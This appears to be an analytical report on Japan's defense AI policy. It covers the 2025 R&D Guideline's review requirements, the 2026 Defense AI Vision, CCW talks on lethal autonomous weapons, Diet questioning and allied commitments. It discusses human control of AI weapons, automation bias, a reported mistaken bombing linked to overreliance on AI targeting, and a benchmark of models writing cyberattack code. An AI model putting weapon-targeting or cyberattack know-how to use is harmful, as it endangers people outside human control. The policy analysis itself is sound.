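A hypothetical small unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) that carries water and food to soldiers would be low-risk. Its AI chooses a route and recognizes people in its way, but the vehicle has no weapon and shares no data with anyone who has one. The Japan Ministry of Defense envisions its actual planned UGVs both transporting supplies and destroying enemy UGVs.

The project office does its own assessment of the vehicle. It might test the vehicle on muddy tracks at night, count how often it fails to detect a soldier lying down, and check that anyone nearby can stop it. The Guideline doesn't require anyone outside the office to review the results. This may be too little scrutiny, because a one-ton vehicle can kill a soldier even if it's unarmed. The ministry drew its two classes with LAWS in mind, so a system's class depends on what its weapons might do, not on how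 dangerous an accident would be.

If the ground forces wanted the same vehicle to destroy enemy UGVs, engineers could add a launcher and train the AI to search for enemy vehicles, rank them and aim, while an operator still fired. The vehicle would leave the low-risk class at the first step because the AI's output would now affect a weapon. The same would happen without a launcher if the supply vehicle sent its camera's detections to a missile crew, since its output would affect the crew's weapon.

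For the legal review, the office would need to describe where troops would use the vehicle and who else might be there. It would also have to explain how the vehicle could tell an enemy UGV from a farm machine, how far fragments would fly, and how late the operator could call off a shot. For A-2, it would need to show who approves each attack and what happens if the radio link fails. If the vehicle holds its fire when the link fails, the project should meet A-2 with little difficulty. If it goes on attacking, the reviewers have to decide whether the judgment someone exercised beforehand is enough. The office might object that A-2 covers only lethal weapons and that an enemy UGV has nobody in it, but that argument would be weak if the warhead could kill people nearby.

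The technical review would then follow the project for years. The Guideline doesn't divide its questions among the review points, but a sensible division might look like this:

| Review point | Evidence the office could bring |
|---|---|
| Before the project starts | A plan for collecting images, and a list of what the operator and the AI each do |
| Before design approval | A design in which the launcher cannot fire without the operator's command |
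| Before testing | Error rates on images the AI has not seen, including civilian vehicles in bad weather |
| Before operational use | Trials with soldiers, including lost radio links and attempts to fool the AI |

A project that starts with the supply vehicle and adds the launcher halfway through is harder to screen, because the legal review is meant to happen before a project starts and the Guideline has no explicit rule for a change of task. The ministry wants both requirements checked repeatedly until development ends, so the natural course would be to stop and hold the legal review before fitting the weapon.

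### Objections to the procedure

When the Guideline appeared, the Japan Times raised two problems, one of which was objectivity, since ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. The ministry's Japanese overview labels both the reviewers and the project office as government, and the only private participants it shows are the outside experts who give opinions in the technical review. The ministry's answer, as far as the Guideline contains one, is that these experts can supply knowledge its staff lack. The appendix also recommends consulting people who know how earlier AI projects failed. Officials have the advantage of being able to see secret plans, but they decide when to ask for outside advice and don't have to follow it.

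The newspaper's other concern was that companies might not disclose data they regard as their intellectual property. Without it, reviewers would struggle to check what a model was trained on. B-4 partly addresses this by requiring the project to document its data and algorithms and name someone accountable, in the company if necessary. But the Guideline doesn't give reviewers the right to demand the data. ATLA could write that right into its contracts, but a company with a valuable commercial model might then not bid, which would work against the minister's second aim.

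The ministry wants bias and reliability at "acceptable" levels, but it gives no numbers and doesn't tell project offices to set any before testing. It justifies this flexibility by saying that research projects vary, and a single error rate would indeed make little sense for both a supply vehicle and an air-combat AI. But each project could still set its own limits in advance. Otherwise, an office can choose its limits after seeing the results and make almost any prototype acceptable.

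Another weakness is that the Guideline came late for the projects the ministry used to illustrate it. Research on the underwater vehicle had finished, and work on the surface vessel and the combat AI was already under way. For such projects, the ministry promised only to consider each case individually, taking into account the Guideline's intent and how far the work had gone. This avoids stopping a project over a procedural rule that didn't exist when it began, but a weapon whose concept never had a legal review under the Guideline might still reach the troops.

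The Guideline covers only research and development, so it appears not to apply to finished foreign products. These would include many of the drones the SDF is buying for coastal defense, and possibly the foreign command software the Ministry of Defense wants to start with. In the Guideline, the ministry rules out introducing any equipment whose use would be illegal, so the principle behind A-1 applies to purchases as well. But a buyer has no equivalent of B-1 to B-7 to work through, and can't redesign a finished product as easily as a prototype.

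### Use since 2025

The ministry left the details of the reviews and the organization of the reviewing bodies to separate rules. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published those rules, any review results or a second version of the Guideline, although it calls the first a "living document". It may have held reviews in private, as one would expect for weapons, but outsiders can't tell whether a project has ever failed or changed its design to pass.

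The small attack drones that would work as a group against boats and armored vehicles should be an early test of the Guideline. Prototype work on them was due to begin in fiscal 2026, well after the Guideline appeared, and their software would help find and destroy targets. If that software uses machine learning, the legal review should have come before the project started. Yamaguchi (2026) credits the Guideline and the 2024 policy with setting the vision and roadmap for Japan's AI-enabled defense systems, but a published decision on a project like this would be much better evidence that the procedure works.

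The ministry has since begun to address what happens after development. According to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), the Defense AI Vision of November 2026 commits the ministry to monitoring AI in use, reassessing it regularly, checking it after updates and returning to an earlier version if necessary. These checks would cover the retraining problem that B-5 leaves out. For AI-equipped systems, the Vision refers to the "relevant rules" on lawful and responsible use, which presumably include the Guideline. The ministry still has to write the plan for carrying out the Vision.

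## How the guideline fits Japan's AI policy and its position on autonomous weapons

The Ministry of Defense promised the Guideline in its July 2024 basic policy on promoting the use of AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (the 2024 Basic Policy, which some English texts call a strategy). The ministry issued the policy to make its scattered AI projects more consistent and to inform the public, companies and foreign governments of its plans.

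The policy starts from a limit of the technology. In the ministry's view, AI finds patterns in data and applies them to a problem, but it can't take in everything going on around people and work out what the problem is. A person has to do that first. AI therefore suits work where someone has identified the problem, a correct answer exists and there is enough good data to learn from. On this basis the ministry chose seven areas:

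| Area | What AI would do |
|---|---|
| Detecting and identifying targets | Sort the growing flow of radar tracks and satellite and aerial images |
| Intelligence | Collect and analyze online posts, radio signals and pictures |
| Command and control | Suggest courses of action to commanders and improve targeting |
| Logistics | Predict the need for parts and repairs, and plan transport |
| Unmanned systems | Steer vehicles, choose their actions and coordinate them with crewed equipment |
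| Cybersecurity | Notice unusual behavior on networks, and resist attacks on AI itself |
| Office work | Take over routine tasks |

In all seven, AI must support human judgment, and people must stay involved. The ministry drew this rule from civilian sources, including a 2019 government statement of principles that describes AI as an advanced tool for assisting people. But the policy doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough or when it is needed. The rule suits software that suggests options to a commander better than it suits an underwater vehicle that chooses its own actions for a week without contact.

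For equipment research, the ministry promised to work out how to put Japan's international commitments into practice and to write its own guideline. It kept that promise in June 2025. It also promised to keep studying how to ensure responsible use during the rest of a system's life, including its introduction and operation. The Guideline did not cover those stages.

### What the Defense AI Vision changes

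The ministry returned to those stages on 27 November 2026, when it replaced the 2024 policy with the Defense AI Vision. According to 日本時事新聞, the ministry cited advances since the earlier policy in AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks across several systems within the authority people give them, and in AI that controls robots. It now wants to change how the SDF fights, whereas the earlier policy mostly dealt with separate uses of AI.

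The Vision has five principles:

1. Humans hold judgment and responsibility.
2. The ministry uses AI responsibly, in line with laws and rules.
3. AI must be safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. The ministry must be able to keep using the technology and data it needs on its own terms.
5. Projects start from the mission, and the ministry introduces and improves AI quickly.

A Kyodo report in The Straits Times, *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), described the wording on the role of humans as stronger than before. The old policy required human involvement, while the new one states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". This makes it clearer who is responsible for a mistake, but a person can be responsible for a decision without having made it. A ship's captain, for example, is responsible for what the crew does while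 the captain sleeps.

The ministry wants to move away from having people merely confirm what an AI produces. People would instead set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to the risk, and step in when necessary. This makes sense, because an officer who approves hundreds of suggestions an hour probably isn't judging any of them. But the change could also let an AI take many steps that nobody approves individually. Whether people gain or lose control depends on how narrow the limits are. The ministry has not yet settled which missions people will supervise in this way, or at which stage.

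The ministry is more definite about command software, where it rules out letting AI make the decisions. The software would narrow the information and options, and show as far as possible the assumptions behind its proposals and how certain they are. Officers would have to compare the proposals with other information instead of simply accepting them. The ministry also plans training to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

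The Vision again has seven areas of use, but it puts radar tracks and satellite images under a broader heading of information analysis and adds an area for training and international missions. The ministry wants to connect the areas so that information passes quickly from analysts to commanders to units in the field. This could move some projects out of the Guideline's low-risk class. For example, software that labels satellite images might no longer be low-risk if its labels went straight to a missile unit.

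The safety principle covers the planned checks on AI in use. Under it, the ministry also wants to be able to trace which data and processing influenced a decision, where technically possible and reasonable.

The rules on suppliers should help with finished foreign products, which appear to fall outside the Guideline. The ministry wants to decide for itself when to update, change, stop or replace such a product, and to check that it could move its data elsewhere when a contract ends. It doesn't insist on Japanese products. These conditions are sensible, but they don't replace testing whether the product can be used lawfully and safely.

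The Vision contains no budget or deadlines. An action plan, still unwritten in early December 2026, is supposed to turn it into projects. Each priority project would have someone in charge, a schedule, resources and measures of success. The ministry's chief digital officer would also become responsible for AI and data. The ministry promises to judge projects by results, such as faster and better decisions or fewer people in danger, rather than by the number of AI systems it installs. Speed is much easier to measure than the quality of a decision, so carelessly chosen measures could favor speed.

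### From a diplomatic position to Requirement A

Japan had a position on autonomous weapons well before it had a defense AI policy. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 Japan told the other members that it had no plan to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Japan later supported a UN General Assembly request for governments' views, and in May 2024 it explained its own in more detail in a working paper.

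According to the paper, Japan does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. It does see a use for weapons that have some autonomy but remain under human control, because they could reduce human error and save labor. Labor is a serious concern for the SDF because Japan's population is shrinking, and the 2024 Basic Policy gives the same reason for using AI.

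Requirement A turned this position into questions for a project office. A-1, the test of lawful use, is based on the paper's statement that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, and A-2 is based on its statements on human involvement. The phrase "responsible chain of human command" comes from eleven principles that the CCW states adopted in 2019, and "appropriate level of human judgment" closely follows the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. Using the same terms presumably makes it easier for Japan to work with the United States, but it also makes Japan's wording vague. American officials have described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible.

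The ministry repeated in the Vision that Japan has no intention of developing such weapons. This is weaker than a ban, because a later government could change its intention without changing a law. The statement also covers only development, so it does not by itself stop Japan from buying such a weapon. The 2024 policy did rule out both developing and introducing equipment that would be illegal to use, but no treaty makes a weapon illegal simply because it is autonomous. Japan also gives up little by making the statement, since few governments would admit to wanting a weapon with no human involvement at all.

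The Guideline gives the statement some practical force because A-2 requires the ministry to cancel a project to develop such a weapon. Without the Guideline, an engineer proposing one might be constrained only by a diplomatic text written for other governments.

### The talks until 2028

A treaty could replace this national policy with an international obligation, but the CCW states are not close to one. At their review conference in November 2026, they failed to agree to start negotiating binding rules, as 日本時事新聞 reported, and left experts to continue drafting a text until 2028. The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up the rest. The conference did not settle whether the text would be binding, so the experts could produce either the basis for a treaty or a set of voluntary principles.

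Japan has left itself room to accept either. In both AI policies the ministry promises to contribute "actively and constructively" to principles and norms that balance humanitarian concerns with security needs, and neither commits Japan to a binding treaty. This may help Japanese diplomats look for a compromise, but it gives little support to the states that want a treaty soon.

The outcome matters to ATLA because the ministry treats A-2 as policy and can rewrite it, but it could not rewrite a treaty obligation. For example, a treaty that required a person to approve each target would rule out a drone that searches an area by itself and attacks what it finds, which A-2 leaves open.

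### Questions in the Diet

On 1 December 2026, four days after the ministry issued the Vision, Taku Yamazoe of the Japanese Communist Party questioned officials about it in an upper house committee. He wanted Japan to lead efforts toward binding rules on LAWS and to drop its plan to introduce AI for command. The party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, published an account of the session that favors his side.

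Yamazoe also asked who would take responsibility if AI led the SDF to give a wrong order or take a wrong action. A ministry official replied that the ministry would continue to study the question. The answer was awkward so soon after a policy whose first principle is that humans bear responsibility. That principle requires a person to answer for a mistake, but doesn't specify whether that person is the operator, the commander or the official who approved the software. The Guideline doesn't settle this either, because the person accountable for the data and algorithms under B-4 may have had no part in a particular attack.

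The sharpest exchange was about the war between Iran and the US and Israel. The ministry had studied the war for lessons and concluded in September 2026 that the SDF must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*. Yamazoe said the ministry had praised a command system from the US company Palantir in its material for making rapid attacks possible. Yamazoe pointed to press reports that overreliance on the system had led to the mistaken bombing of a school, and asked whether the ministry was ignoring that danger.

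The ministry had also credited AI with helping to locate senior Iranian officials so that they could be killed. When asked whether the ministry approved of such a first strike, the head of its defense policy bureau said that the material was not a judgment under international law. A military may well want to study how a weapon performed separately from whether the war was legal, but that doesn't explain leaving out the bombed school, if the ministry did leave it out, because hitting the wrong target is also a failure of performance.

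Yamazoe connected this with the foreign command software in the August 2026 budget request, and warned that the SDF might attack other countries' territory under the direction of American AI. The more realistic risk is that Japanese officers come to depend on targets an American system proposes without being able to check how it found them, since buying the software would not in itself put Japanese troops under American command. In the Vision, the ministry promises to keep Japan's decisions its own while making its systems work better with those of the United States, and its choice of software should soon test whether it can do both.

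### Commitments made with other countries

Japan has also joined two non-binding efforts that cover military AI more broadly than the CCW talks. One is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Japan and 45 other states had endorsed by November 2023. It was one of the commitments the ministry had in mind when it promised the Guideline. Its ten measures match the Guideline fairly closely:

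| What the Declaration asks states to do | Nearest part of the Guideline |
|---|---|
| Have their armed forces adopt principles for responsible AI | The Guideline as a whole |
| Ensure lawful use, for example through legal reviews | A-1 |
| Have senior officials oversee systems with serious consequences | Decisions by a ministry body on high-risk systems |
| Reduce unintended bias | B-3 |
| Have staff take appropriate care in developing and using AI | B-1, and the reviews in general |
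| Let defense staff audit the methods, data and design | B-4 |
| Train users to understand the AI and not rely on it too much | B-2 |
| Give each system a clear, defined use | The concept described for the legal review |
| Test systems throughout their lives | B-5, until development ends |
| Build in ways to notice failures and switch systems off | B-1 and B-6 |

The main difference is that the Declaration's duties extend beyond development to deployment and use. For instance, it asks states to make sure that systems that keep learning have not lost important safety features. Under the Guideline, an office can check that a prototype has a working off switch and that soldiers can learn to use it, but not whether a software update has broken the switch three years later or the trained soldiers have left. The Vision covers updates in principle, but the ministry still has to assign people to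 do the work.

The other effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where more than 60 states, including Japan, supported a call to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, Japan also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", which went further than the first summit's call on keeping people involved and on testing.

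American support for this kind of commitment has weakened. In January 2026 the US defense department issued an AI strategy that stresses rapid adoption. The same month, it ordered its offices to list their data within 30 days, as part of a campaign against units that refuse to share. In February the United States did not join the declaration at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain. These actions do not amount to withdrawing from the Political Declaration. Japan could carry out the ten measures without American support, because each state that endorsed them made its own promise. But Japan would find it harder to apply them to American software if the supplier no longer had to follow them at home.

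### How far the civilian rules reach

Japan's civilian rules on AI have influenced the Guideline, but they don't control what ATLA builds. The Guideline is most closely connected to the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024. These voluntary guidelines cover everyone who uses AI in their work, including public bodies, so in a sense they apply to the defense ministry. However, they include a caveat that government bodies may need different treatment. The defense ministry concluded in the 2024 Basic Policy that not all of their content suited defense, and it picked out the parts it considered useful.

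Many of these reappear in Requirement B, such as controlling bias, protecting systems from attack and keeping people able to intervene. Others are changed or missing. Under the business guidelines, developers should document their data and algorithms so that third parties can check them as far as possible, whereas under the Guideline officials do most of the checking. The business guidelines also have a section on privacy, but Requirement B has no separate condition for it. This omission could matter for a drone that films a town, though perhaps not for a missile boat.

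The 2025 AI promotion law adds few limits. The Diet passed it mainly to encourage research and use, and it contains no penalties for misusing AI and no test for weapons. The government's guidance under the law is also voluntary. In the Vision, the ministry takes account of related laws and of the national AI Basic Plan, which the government draws up under the 2025 law. *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes a draft revision of that plan, which links the use of autonomous AI directly to economic, technological and defense strength. Civilian policy thus gives the ministry another reason to adopt AI, while the limits on AI weapons come from international humanitarian law and the ministry's own rules.

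Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, develops ways to test AI. The defense ministry promised to cooperate with it and to use its work in defense research where necessary, but the institute has no role in approving weapons. 日本時事新聞 reported that the institute had tested how well general-purpose models with downloadable weights could develop code for cyberattacks. One of them, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80 points out of 16, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. A test like this could help the ministry judge the risks of a model it wants to adapt for cyber defense, but it would not measure whether a drone can tell a landing craft from a fishing boat.

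### Too cautious or too permissive

The argument for moving faster is that long reviews and unclear rules are themselves dangerous, given what AI has already done in war. Nagashima, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Tokyo think tank, describes how militaries can combine targeting information from drones and satellites with precise missiles to find and destroy targets quickly, citing Ukraine and Israel. If an opponent can do this in minutes, an SDF that takes an hour may lose its ships or launchers before it can respond. The ministry drew a similar lesson from Iran.

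However, rules don't necessarily slow adoption. Yamaguchi traces the ministry's work on AI to the mid-2010s and finds that it gained momentum after the 2024 policy and the 2025 Guideline. This timing is consistent with Nakatani's hope that the Guideline would attract companies, but it doesn't prove that the documents sped up the work, because AI was also improving rapidly and the defense budget was growing.

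Disarmament groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition want a binding treaty that keeps meaningful human control over the use of force. They doubt that machines can make the judgments the law requires, and they fear that nobody will be held responsible for the deaths machines cause. Japan's position is too permissive by their standard, because it firmly rules out only weapons with no human involvement.

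Much of what the ministry wants from AI lies between these positions. Software that sorts radar tracks in seconds could give a commander more time to think, and few critics of autonomous weapons would object to that. It would be a problem if the SDF used that time to attack sooner, because an officer would then have no more time than before to notice that a building on the target list is a school.
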